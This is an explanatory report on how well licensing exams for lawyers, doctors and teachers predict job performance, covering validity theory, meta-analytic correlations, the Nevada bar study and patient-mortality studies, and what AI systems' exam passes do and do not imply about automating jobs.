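# Do professional exam scores predict which job tasks AI can do?

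## What licensing exams test and why AI results on them matter

People must pass a licensing exam before they can legally practise a profession such as medicine, law or accounting. A certification exam leads to a title rather than legal permission to practise. For example, a licensed doctor may take one to become a board-certified plastic surgeon. Both kinds of exam exist mainly to protect the public from people who do not know enough to do the work safely. Since late 2022, researchers and AI companies have given these exams to AI systems, which now pass most of the written ones. Many people have taken the results as forecasts of which jobs AI will take over, but exam makers did not design these tests for forecasting, even about people.

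The line between licences and certificates is blurred. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) point out in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* that teachers need a "certificate" to work, which makes it in effect a licence. They report that the United States has more than 1,100 licensed occupations, from doctors to auctioneers and barbers, and that about 30% of American workers are in them. In the European Union, 43% of workers held a licence or a certificate in 2015, according to Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, who studied occupational exams for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Such exams are less common among managers, shop staff and farm workers, so for a large part of the economy there are no exam results to extrapolate from.

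### How an exam is built

The American bar exam, which people usually have to pass to practise law, is a good example. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit organisation, writes questions for 54 of the 56 US jurisdictions. It starts with a practice analysis, a survey that asks new lawyers which tasks they do, how often, and how much each one matters. The latest dates from 2019, according to McKinley and Donahue (2023) in the NCBE's magazine. From the answers, the test makers list the knowledge and skills a beginner needs, then draw up a blueprint that sets how many questions of each format go to each topic and how much each part counts. Professors, practitioners and judges review the draft questions and reject those they find too "nitpicky". The NCBE tries out the rest before they count towards anyone's score, and drops those that are too hard or too easy to help decide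 who passes.

The version that most states use, the Uniform Bar Examination, takes twelve hours over two days. SMU's *Uniform Bar Examination*, a law school's guide for candidates, gives the format:

| Part | What the candidate does | Time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | Answers 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 50% |
| Multistate Essay Examination | Writes six essays | 3 hours | 30% |
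| Multistate Performance Test | Completes two writing tasks, about 90 minutes each | 3 hours | 20% |

One of McKinley and Donahue's sample multiple-choice questions describes a construction worker who is suing an insulation manufacturer over an illness. Right after the first two depositions, the manufacturer asks the court for judgment without a trial, arguing that the worker has no evidence that his employer ever used its insulation. The candidate picks the worker's best response from four choices. That takes knowledge of procedure and some skill in applying it, but the facts are already sorted and the right answer is one of the choices. In the performance test, the candidate gets a file of interviews, police reports and other papers, some contradictory, along with a small library of statutes and court opinions. The candidate then has to write the legal analysis that a junior lawyer would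 write.

McKinley and Donahue place these parts on a scale that G. E. Miller drew up for medical education in 1990, with the levels "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". They put the multiple-choice questions and essays at "knows how" and the performance test at "shows how". The top level, "does", is the job itself. Four-fifths of the bar score comes from a written exam that mainly tests professional knowledge. The remaining fifth comes from the performance test, which is close to a practical exam, in which the candidate carries out a piece of the work and graders mark the result.

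The NextGen exam, which the NCBE first held in July 2026, is replacing this format. 2,640 people took it that month (NCBE, *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination*, 2026). The new exam lasts nine hours and adds skills such as counselling clients and negotiating. The NCBE will offer the old exam for the last time in February 2028 (NCBE, 2026). The well-known AI results of 2023 are all from the old exam.

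The last step in building an exam is setting the cut score, the line between pass and fail. It is supposed to mark "minimum competence", the least that a beginner must know to practise without endangering the public, and people have to decide where that is. American jurisdictions set different lines for the same bar exam. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* lists passing scores for 2018 from 260 out of 400 in Alabama to 280 in Alaska. A candidate who scored 268 would have passed in New York, where the line was 266, but failed in Massachusetts, where it was 270. *Building a Better Bar*, a 2020 study from the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System, argued that after more than a century the profession still had no agreed, evidence-based definition of minimum competence. Wherever the line falls, some competent candidates will score just below it and some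 incompetent ones just above it, and Margolis and colleagues note that no testing programme can identify them.

### Coverage, prediction and correlation

Testing specialists judge an exam first by its validity. Kane (2009), then the NCBE's director of research, uses the definition in the profession's common standards, which defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. The same exam can therefore be more valid for one interpretation or use than for another. For example, a bar score may be good evidence that a candidate knows contract law but poor evidence that the candidate will serve future clients well.

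Much of the confusion about AI and exams comes from conflating two questions about validity. The first is whether the exam's questions match the knowledge and skills the job needs, which experts judge by comparing the exam with the practice analysis. The second is whether people with higher scores go on to do the job better. Answering that requires a follow-up study that compares scores with a later outcome, as when researchers compare law school admission scores with first-year grades. An exam can cover the right material and still predict job performance poorly. If nearly everyone who passes knows enough law, for instance, the difference between good and poor lawyers will lie in something else, such as diligence.

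Follow-up studies usually report a correlation, written r, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measures move together. At 0 the exam score gives no help in guessing performance, at least along a straight line, and at 1 it fixes performance exactly. Suppose that both measures are in standard deviations from the average, the usual unit of spread. The best straight-line forecast is then

predicted performance = r × exam score.

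With r = 0.3, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam has a predicted performance only 0.6 above average. The square of r gives the share of the variation in performance that goes along with the variation in scores. The last column below, which assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, may be easier to picture:

| Correlation (r) | Share of variation (r²) | Of 100 people in the top half on the exam, number in the top half at work |
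|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75 |

A test whose scores correlate with job performance at r = 0.3 can be useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people a year, but it is a weak basis for judging one applicant. A correlation measured in one group carries over to another only if the two groups are alike in the ways that produced it.

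### What the test makers claim

The makers of licensing exams justify them by the material they cover, and Kane writes that licensure does not "claim to predict how well candidates will perform if admitted to practice". Susan Case, then the NCBE's director of testing, explained why in The Bar Examiner in November 2009. No fair and measurable standard of success, she wrote, fits lawyers in every kind of practice. Candidates who fail never practise, so nobody can find out how they would have done. Even with good data, poor performance among licensed lawyers might mean only that the passing score was too low. She added that lawyers who know the law well can still let clients down because they are disorganised or dishonest, or drink too much.

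Kane says that competence in the tested material is necessary but not sufficient for good practice, and that candidates with higher scores will not necessarily do better than those with lower scores. An AI system's percentile on a licensing exam therefore means little, since the test makers vouch only for the line between pass and fail, not for the ranking above it. Buckendahl (2023) used the driving test as a comparison in *Evaluating Licensure Exams*, a presentation to a Californian licensing board.

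An AI system that passes a licensing exam has also met only one of several conditions for a licence. The Association of Social Work Boards (2020) describes a pass as a sign of the minimum needed to practise safely on the first day, and its member boards weigh it together with a degree and, for some licences, supervised experience. Mueller, writing on behalf of the American physical therapy boards in *AI, ChatGPT, and Licensing Exams*, argues that even if AI can pass, the exam remains a sound test of human candidates, who still have to complete their training and an internship or residency.

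The test makers' position is not quite consistent. Kane predicts that candidates below the passing score would have substantial difficulties in practice, but by Case's own argument nobody can check this. The National Research Council's *Testing Teacher Candidates* (2001) describes a split among specialists. Some held that evidence of coverage is enough for a teacher licensing test and that anything more is impossible to get. Others wanted proof that the tests have some power to identify competent beginners. The council's committee favored collecting more evidence. It saw ways around the missing data, because many people who fail teach anyway, in private schools or on emergency licences, and because states set different passing scores on the same test. A test can also predict performance without being designed to, so the test makers' modest claims don't settle whether their tests do.

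### How exams became a yardstick for AI

Staneva and colleagues mention three practical advantages of using exams to evaluate AI: objective grading, tasks that come from an analysis of real jobs, and a passing score that allows a comparison with human beginners.

OpenAI brought the practice to wide attention when it launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The announcement, *GPT-4*, reported results on a range of exams written for people. It led with a simulated bar exam, on which OpenAI said the model scored around the top 10% of test takers. Fortune (2023) reported the percentiles the same day. In the sentence announcing human-level exam results, OpenAI also called GPT-4 "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

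Two months later, Noever and Ciolino (2023) explicitly linked exam results to jobs in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset: The First 500 Jobs for Large Language Models*. They invited readers to imagine an employer looking at ChatGPT's résumé. The study tested two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 6,137 multiple-choice questions from 1,149 certifications, most of them in computing. GPT-3 passed 39% of the exams without preparation, with a pass mark of 70%.

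That figure deserves little weight. The questions came mostly from public practice exams, plus 49 synthetic tests, and there were only about five per certification. A candidate who gets half of all such questions right has about a 31% chance of scoring at least 70% on a four-question test, but almost no chance on a 200-question exam. Zhang and Chen (2022) give the same reason for the length of the bar exam's multiple-choice part, which is that longer tests produce more consistent scores. GPT-3.5 also passed the tests for wine and beer tasters although it cannot taste, so questions about a job can evidently be very different from the work itself.

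Both episodes are history now, and AI developers have long since replaced the models involved. The inference from exam to job has outlasted them.

### The inference in five links

Kane treats every use of a test score as a chain of inferences, and if one inference is doubtful, so is the conclusion. The argument from an AI system passing an exam to the automation of a job requires five inferences.

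1. The score reflects knowledge. It may not if the exam questions, or close copies of them, were in the data from which the model learned, a problem known as contamination.
2. In people, scores on knowledge tests predict job performance. The test makers do not claim this, so the case for it has to come from studies that follow test takers into work.
3. The same relation holds for AI. A person who can answer hard questions about contracts can usually do a good deal else that lawyers do. Staneva and colleagues warn against assuming this of a machine, where success on one task need not come from a general ability that would also produce success on another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a similar objection soon after the GPT-4 launch.
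4. The exam covers the tasks that make up the job. *Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017) complains that the bar exam makes candidates memorise hundreds of rules they will never use, and licenses lawyers who cannot interview a client or negotiate. The gap is not peculiar to law. In a review of German vocational exams that Staneva and colleagues cite, 60% of the assessment instruments targeted skills specific to the occupation and only 9% social skills such as communication.
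5. Ability leads to automation. An AI system that can do a task in a test may still not do it in actual use in place of a person. Staneva and colleagues expect that in some tasks machines will complete only a part, and that workers will gain new duties in supervising them. In licensed professions there is a further obstacle, because the law reserves certain work for people who hold the licence.

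## How strongly written tests predict job performance in people

Psychologists who study hiring have investigated since the early 1900s whether test scores predict job performance. Current estimates suggest that job knowledge tests predict performance about as well as anything else an employer can use, with an average correlation of about 0.40. The best available estimate for certification exams is about half that. Both figures include statistical corrections that raise them above the correlations researchers observe, and specialists disagree about one of these corrections.

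### Where the raw correlations come from

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, call predictive validity the most important practical property of a hiring method. Researchers estimate it in two ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants and later compare the scores of those hired with their job performance. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and compare the scores with their current performance. About 80% of the studies in pooled analyses are concurrent, according to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Both designs usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, though some studies use sales or production records.

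The correlation from such a study tends to understate how well the test predicts job performance. One reason is that supervisors disagree. When two supervisors rate the same group of workers, their ratings typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6, a figure psychologists call interrater reliability. Part of each rating reflects the supervisor's own quirks, which no test of the worker can predict. Counting output instead of using ratings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Sackett and two co-authors measured how many items supermarket cashiers processed per minute, one week's speed correlated with another's at 0.80.

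The other reason is range restriction. Researchers can observe job performance only in people who were hired. If the employer hired the high scorers, their scores lie close together, and other things account for more of the differences in their performance. The correlation between scores and performance is then lower than it would be if the employer had hired every applicant.

### The two corrections

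To correct for unreliable ratings, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability:

r₁ = r / √(reliability)

The simplest correction for range restriction is known as Thorndike's Case II, after a 1949 book on personnel selection:

r₂ = U × r₁ / √(1 + r₁² × (U² − 1))

Here U is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If hiring did not narrow the spread of scores, U is 1 and the formula changes nothing.

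Take a study with an observed correlation of 0.20, a rating reliability of 0.60 and a U of 1.5:

1. r₁ = 0.20 / √0.60 = 0.26
2. r₂ = 1.5 × 0.258 / √(1 + 0.258² × 1.25) = 0.37

The reliability correction comes first because the reliability figure also comes from the people hired. Together the two steps have nearly doubled the correlation, so the corrected figure depends heavily on the inputs, which researchers often have to borrow from other studies.

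Estimates of the ratings' reliability vary. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, put the average between 0.50 and 0.60. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) found 0.61 for ratings collected for research but 0.45 for ratings employers made for administrative purposes. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) gives 0.68 for non-managerial jobs. Lower reliability leads to a larger correction, so the first step of the example gives 0.30 with a reliability of 0.45 but 0.24 with a reliability of 0.68.

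Case II also assumes that the employer chose people on the test alone, which Sackett and colleagues call exceedingly rare. Other formulas handle selection on several criteria at once. A licensing exam comes closer to selecting on the test alone than most hiring tests do, since everyone below the passing score is excluded. But Case II also assumes that the straight-line relation between scores and job performance among those who passed continues below the passing score. This is hard to check for a licensing exam because most people who fail never practise.

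### What the pooled studies found

A typical study covers only 40 to 70 employees, so its result can be far off by chance. Meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, averages out much of this error. Schmidt and Hunter used it to summarise 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods, and their estimates were the standard figures for more than two decades. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens published revised estimates, most of them lower. The table gives both sets of estimates for four methods, and the range that should contain the true correlation in the middle 80% of settings.

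| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Middle 80% of settings (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned, job-related questions) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample test (the applicant does part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test (general reasoning) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |

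The old figure for cognitive ability came from a US Department of Labor study of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Its correlation with job performance ranged from 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. Based on this evidence, Schmidt and Hunter gave general mental ability a special place among hiring methods and judged other methods by how much they improved on its predictions.

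The revision moved job-specific methods above measures of general traits in the ranking. This favors written exams, which sample the knowledge a particular job needs. The estimate for work samples fell the most, and it is now lower than one might expect for a test that copies the job.

The last column matters as much as the averages because a job knowledge test's correlation with performance may be 0.23 in one setting and 0.57 in another. Sackett and colleagues see no clear reason why such a test should work better for accountants than for engineers. They suspect that, for hiring methods in general, much of the variation comes from how carefully people design the methods and what the performance ratings include.

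### The dispute over range restriction

The revision rests largely on the criticism that earlier meta-analysts overcorrected concurrent studies. Calculating U requires the spread of scores among applicants, which usually only predictive studies have, so they applied the average U from those studies to all the rest. In a concurrent study, though, the employer normally did not use the test to choose the workers, so hiring has barely narrowed their scores. Applying the average U to these studies therefore inflates the estimated correlation. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating the restriction.

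This overcorrection explains the fall for cognitive ability but not the falls for job knowledge tests and work samples. Schmidt and Hunter note that the data for those two methods did not allow a correction for range restriction. The lower work sample figure matches newer data. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity* (Roth and colleagues, 2005) found an observed correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable ratings. The drop for job knowledge tests, from 0.48 to 0.40, must likewise come from a different set of studies or a different reliability figure.

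The main objection in the journals is that concurrent studies can also suffer from range restriction. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, described conditions under which the effect is large. If these conditions are common, many of the revised figures are too low. Sackett and colleagues accept that these conditions can occur. But they calculate that the effect is large only if the new test correlates at about 0.70 or more with whatever the employer originally used to choose applicants, and the employer hired no more than about one applicant in ten. Different hiring methods usually correlate with each other at 0.50 or less, so they doubt that the average study meets these conditions.

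Much of the argument is about the Department of Labor data, which came from the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of ability tests. Nobody had recorded the spread of scores among applicants. John Hunter, who analysed the data, used the spread among workers in all jobs combined as a stand-in, and concluded that applicants' scores varied about 50% more than those of workers within one job. That is the U of 1.5 in the example above. In a separate paper, Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to the original technical reports and found less restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A Reply to Commentaries on "Revisiting the Design of Selection Systems"*, lowered that estimate again, because people who apply for the same job differ less from one another than the whole workforce does. They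 also ran Hunter's analysis on a newer set of about 38,000 people. The choice among these values of U changes the worked example a good deal:

| Estimate of range restriction | U | Corrected correlation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter's analysis | 1.49 | 0.37 |
| Salgado and Moscoso's re-analysis | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| The re-analysis, adjusted for job-specific applicants | 1.16 | 0.30 |
| Newer data, with the same adjustment | 1.06 | 0.27 |

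Critics replied that predictive and concurrent studies of ability tests find similar raw correlations, which suggests that the range of scores is similarly restricted in both. Sackett and colleagues answered with a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and others. The average raw correlation there was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 where the employer hired on it. We would expect this pattern if hiring on a test narrows the range of scores. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues continued the criticism in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), but Sackett and colleagues have the stronger argument against applying one large correction to every study.

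Newer data point to even lower figures for cognitive ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Sackett co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on the revision.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, reached a similar result in a different way. They examined 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep fall over time, at the extreme from about 0.65 to about 0.16. They attribute the fall to the spread of education. Employers now use degrees to screen for ability, so applicants for a given job are more alike than they used to be, and a test has smaller differences to detect. They also found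 that correcting for range restriction now makes little difference in about three-quarters of cases. Licensed professions have long screened candidates in this way, since most must finish a professional degree before they take the exam.

### What the ratings leave out

Nearly all these correlations are with supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Murphy (2023) warns in *Interpreting validity evidence* that such ratings often have an uncertain relation to how effective people are at work. Correcting for unreliability does not solve this, because two supervisors can agree and both be wrong. Cucina and Hayes (2023) note in *Rumors of General Mental Ability's Demise Are the Next Red Herring* that cognitive ability predicts skill at aiming and firing a handgun better than it predicts supervisors' ratings.

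A low correlation can therefore mean that the test misses much of the job, or that the rating covers more than the test was meant to predict. Sackett and colleagues suggest that ratings now give more weight to teamwork and other interpersonal work, which ability tests predict less well. They also distinguish typical performance, which depends on how hard someone works day to day, from maximum performance, which is what the person can do when trying hard. In a US Army project in the 1980s, observers with checklists watched soldiers do set tasks such as repairing a broken radio. Most soldiers probably did their best while being watched, and Sackett and colleagues expect ability to predict such results better than it predicts everyday work. A test may thus predict whether someone can do a technical task better than it predicts how good an employee they will be.

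### What a correlation of 0.40 means for one person

Suppose that a job knowledge test correlates with performance at 0.40, and that both follow a bell curve. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average, which is better than about 98% of applicants, has a predicted performance of

0.40 × 2 = 0.8

standard deviations above average, or better than about 79%. Actual results scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.40²) = 0.92. The chance that this person does better than the median colleague is the chance that a bell-curve variable falls below 0.8 / 0.92 = 0.87, which is about 81%. Roughly one in five people with such a score will do worse than the median. About 80% of them will end up somewhere between 0.4 standard deviations below average and 2.0 above it.

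The calculation treats colleagues as typical applicants. In a firm that has already picked the best of them, the chance would be lower.

A correlation of 0.40 looks much weaker when squared, since it explains only 16% of the variation in performance. Oh and Le object to judging tests this way. The predicted gain in performance rises in proportion to the correlation, so a test with a correlation of 0.40 is worth twice as much to an employer as one with 0.20, even though its squared correlation is four times as large.

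Employers can predict performance better by combining methods. Using the revised figures, Sackett and colleagues calculate that six common methods together, including structured interviews and integrity tests, would correlate with job performance at 0.61. Without the cognitive ability test, the correlation would fall only to 0.56. The full set would still leave more than 60% of the variation in performance unexplained.

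### From hiring tests to licensing exams

The US Office of Personnel Management's guide *Job Knowledge Tests* counts licensing exams as a kind of job knowledge test. Licensing exams and the job knowledge tests used in hiring are both usually multiple-choice, and test makers often base both on an analysis of the job. But an employer writes or buys a hiring test for a particular job and can use it to rank applicants, whereas a licensing exam covers a whole occupation and its scores only determine who passes.

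How well a test predicts job performance seems to depend on what it is used for. *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues, 2025) pooled 87 samples, including some from certification exams, a category in which it includes exams for law, medicine and education. Across the 62 samples with data on job performance, the average corrected correlation was 0.30, below the 0.40 in the 2022 revision. The correlation was 0.47 for tests that employers used to hire or promote people and 0.21 for tests used for certification. At a correlation of 0.21, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam has a predicted job performance only 0.42 standard deviations above average, and about a 67% chance of outperforming the median colleague.

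Breadth may be part of the explanation. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for tests written for a specific job, but 0.21 for tests that covered an occupation. A lawyer who drafts wills rarely uses the criminal procedure she learned for the bar exam, so her score on those questions is weak evidence of how well she does her work. But most certification exams are occupation-wide, so the averages cannot separate the effect of breadth from that of purpose. An average also may not hold for every profession, which is why direct follow-ups, such as the Nevada bar study and those of physicians, deserve extra weight.

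Van Iddekinge and colleagues also examined why knowledge tests predict performance. In their data, job knowledge fully accounted for the link between cognitive ability and performance, meaning that more able people did better because they knew more about the job. It accounted for only part of the benefit of experience and none of the benefit of conscientiousness.

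## Bar, medical and teaching exams compared with results at work

Most studies comparing the licensing exam scores of lawyers, doctors and teachers with their later performance at work found that higher scorers do slightly better. The evidence is strongest for hospital doctors, where patients of higher-scoring doctors die slightly less often. It is weakest for lawyers. When colleagues and judges rated several hundred new lawyers in Nevada, the ratings barely correlated with bar exam scores.

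### Ratings of new lawyers in Nevada

The Nevada study grew out of a disagreement between David Faigman, a law school dean who attacked California's high passing score in a newspaper in 2017, and Rick Trachok of the Nevada Board of Bar Examiners, who defended the exam. According to UC Law SF (2025), Faigman's school, neither had data on whether bar scores are related to good lawyering, so they decided to collect some. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Both men are co-authors, which gives some protection against a study designed to favor one side.

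Kwon, Trachok and Faigman, in *The Nevada Bar Exam Study*, describe the design. The team approached all 1,414 lawyers who had practised in Nevada for between one and five years, and 524 of them (37%) took part. In autumn 2021 the participants rated themselves and named supervisors, peers and judges, who then rated them too. The survey drew on earlier research by two Berkeley professors, Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, who had identified 26 factors in effective lawyering. It covered five abilities:

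- analysing problems and reasoning to a conclusion
- understanding legal concepts and finding solutions in legal sources
- picking out the relevant facts and issues in a case
- producing well-organised work
- writing clearly and persuasively

Faigman and Trachok wrote in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) that scores on the multiple-choice part had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. The essays and the performance test did no better, except that judges' ratings had a modest correlation with scores on the written parts. UC Law SF adds that nearly half of the lawyers who had failed at their first attempt did at least as well in practice as those who had passed. If the exam did not predict performance at all, about half of them would do at least as well as the typical first-time passer.

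The authors conclude that the results call the usefulness of these tests into question. How damaging the results are depends on what one should have expected. The average correlation for certification exams in the pooled data of Van Iddekinge and colleagues was 0.21 after correction. Undoing only the correction for unreliable ratings, with a reliability of 0.60, gives

0.21 × √0.60 = 0.16.

A correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3% of the variation in ratings, which most people would call negligible. In a sample of 524, chance alone could move the observed correlation from about 0.08 to 0.25, so Nevada's bar exam may be no worse at predicting performance than the average certification exam.

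Some features of the study probably lowered the correlation. The lawyers chose their own raters, and people rarely choose someone who thinks badly of them. When ratings are all favourable, there is little variation for a test to predict. Everyone in the sample had also eventually passed the exam, which narrows the range of scores.

However, the survey covered legal analysis and writing, which the exam is meant to test, so the low correlation is hard to attribute to ratings that reward teamwork. The correlation was modest for judges' ratings, which may be because judges read lawyers' filings and watch them argue, and so see more of what the exam tests. It could also be due to chance, since the team compared several parts of the exam with several groups of raters.

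The study could not show whether people below the passing score would make bad lawyers, because everyone in it eventually passed. Kwon and colleagues accept that there is probably some score below which nobody should get a licence. But the study does undermine the belief that states with higher passing scores get better lawyers.

A much smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. For *Does the Multistate Bar Exam Validly Measure Attorney Competence?* (2021), Steven Foster gave a mock exam to 16 experienced lawyers, and all of them failed. Sixteen people are too few for an estimate, but lawyers can evidently practise for years without much of the memorised knowledge the exam requires.

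The Nevada findings have changed policy. Trachok, who had defended the national multiple-choice exam, told UC Law SF that he would not have been willing to drop it without the study. From February 2027, Nevada will replace it with a multiple-choice test of foundational law that students can take during law school, 60 hours of supervised practice, and a performance test. The study gives little support for adding the performance test, since performance test scores predicted the ratings no better than the rest of the exam.

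### Lawyers who get into trouble

Disciplinary records, which avoid the problem of friendly raters, have been the main evidence for the other side of the debate over the bar exam.

Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted in California between 1975 and 2016. They had no individual bar scores, so they estimated them in two steps. From each lawyer's law school they estimated a score on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and from that a bar score. All graduates of a school thus got the same estimate. They then modelled the chance that a lawyer would face discipline over a 35-year career:

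| Estimated bar score (California scale) | Chance of discipline within 35 years |
|---|---|
| 1552.5 (average first-time passer) | 3.7% |
| 1440 (the passing score at the time) | 8.8% |
| 1350 | 16.8% |
| 1330 | 19% |

These figures come more from comparing law schools than from comparing individual lawyers. Graduates of less selective schools may work in different kinds of practice, with clients who are more likely to complain, and that difference would appear in the model as an effect of the exam. The bottom rows are especially unreliable because nobody could become a lawyer in California with a final score of 1330. Anderson and Muller say that they infer no causal link and that the true effect may be larger or smaller.

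Anderson and Muller had one piece of individual data, the month in which each lawyer joined the bar. Most people who join in December passed at the first attempt, while most who join in June had failed before. After adjusting for exceptions to this pattern, Anderson and Muller estimate that about 3.8% of first-time passers face discipline within 35 years, against more than 12% of repeaters. This is better evidence than the model, but by this estimate almost nine in ten repeaters still have a clean record after 35 years.

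Jeffrey Kinsler found a similar pattern in Tennessee, where lawyers who needed more attempts to pass were more likely to face discipline, including for incompetence and lack of diligence. Muller's blog, Excess of Democracy, lists a Connecticut study in which failing the exam predicted later discipline even after controlling for character and fitness variables. According to Anderson and Muller, that link lost statistical significance once the Connecticut researchers controlled for law school rank and grades. The exam result may therefore add little to a prediction based on rank and grades.

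*Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) compared passing scores with discipline rates in up to 48 jurisdictions from 2013 to 2018, and found no relationship between passing scores and complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions. This is weak evidence against the findings above. Anderson and Muller found almost no discipline in the first ten years of practice, so the cases from 2013 to 2018 mostly involve lawyers who had joined the bar long before, sometimes under different rules. States may also differ in how hard they pursue complaints.

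The best-designed study in this group is *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021). Until the 1980s, four states each let graduates of one local law school practise without taking the bar exam, an arrangement called diploma privilege. The study compares graduates of those schools before and after the states abolished it, using lawyers in neighbouring states to account for general trends. It includes people who would have failed the exam, whom almost every other study misses.

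The bar exam requirement made little difference to the share of lawyers publicly sanctioned in their first ten years of practice. Within 25 years, it had reduced that share from 5.1% to 3.9%, according to the conclusion reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021). The exam may not account for the whole reduction, because the states changed other rules at about the same time, such as adding an ethics exam or barring applicants with felony convictions.

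Discipline is a poor measure of how well lawyers do their work. It is rare (97.3% of the Californian lawyers had no public record of it), it usually comes late in a career, and it covers dishonesty as well as incompetence. A lawyer can do mediocre work for a whole career without being disciplined. The discipline studies provide evidence that people who struggle with the exam have a somewhat higher risk of serious failure, but almost no evidence about the difference between an adequate lawyer and a very good one.

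### Doctors' scores and patients' deaths

In medicine, exam scores can be compared with patient outcomes, which matter more to patients than any rating of their doctor. American doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. In *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care*, Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues (2023) linked the scores of 1,765 doctors to 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019. The patients had heart failure, a heart attack, a stroke, pneumonia or chronic lung disease. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, hospitals and doctors.

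For each standard deviation increase in a doctor's exam score, the odds that a patient died in hospital were 5.51% lower. (The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving.) Hospital stays were also 1.34% shorter, a difference that Norcini and colleagues consider too small to matter in practice.

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the same data with a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. The result was nearly identical. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of patient death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). In their sample 2.66% of patients died, so a doctor with the higher score would lose about 25 patients in 1,000 instead of 27.

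Their model also allows a rough comparison with the correlations from hiring research. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses for the odds of death, doctors differed from one another with a variance of 0.19, or a standard deviation of 0.44. A score one standard deviation higher lowered the same quantity by 0.07. The correlation between a doctor's exam score and the doctor's own effect on mortality is therefore about

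0.07 / 0.44 = 0.16.

This is close to the average of 0.21 for certification exams. The scores account for only 2% or 3% of the differences between doctors. Doctors account for about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying, and hospitals account for 12%.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a commentary published on a medical education blog, criticises nearly every aspect of the Norcini study. Several of the study's authors work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, and candidates' fees paid for the research. Outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis because they do not have the scores. The study left out patients who moved between hospitals. It also left out doctors who described themselves as hospitalists, who specialise in caring for hospital patients, even though it measured hospital outcomes.

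The blog's main objection is that a patient's outcome depends on colleagues, specialists, radiologists and intensive care staff as well as on any one doctor. That is true, but crediting the wrong doctor usually makes a real association harder to detect and would not easily create a false one.

A more serious worry is that training programmes use USMLE scores to choose among applicants. High scorers may therefore get better training and better jobs, and their patients may benefit from those rather than from what the exam measured. Another reason for caution is that Abulela and colleagues found 17% lower odds of dying among patients of doctors who had graduated abroad, a difference as large as that associated with three standard deviations of exam score. Either these doctors are unusually good, or the model doesn't account for something about the patients they treat.

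*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) addresses some of these objections. It covers 6,898 newly trained US hospitalists and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The doctors had taken the internal medicine certification exam, which follows residency, their years of supervised hospital training. The study compared doctors within the same hospital, so high scorers could not look better simply because better hospitals had hired them. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter.

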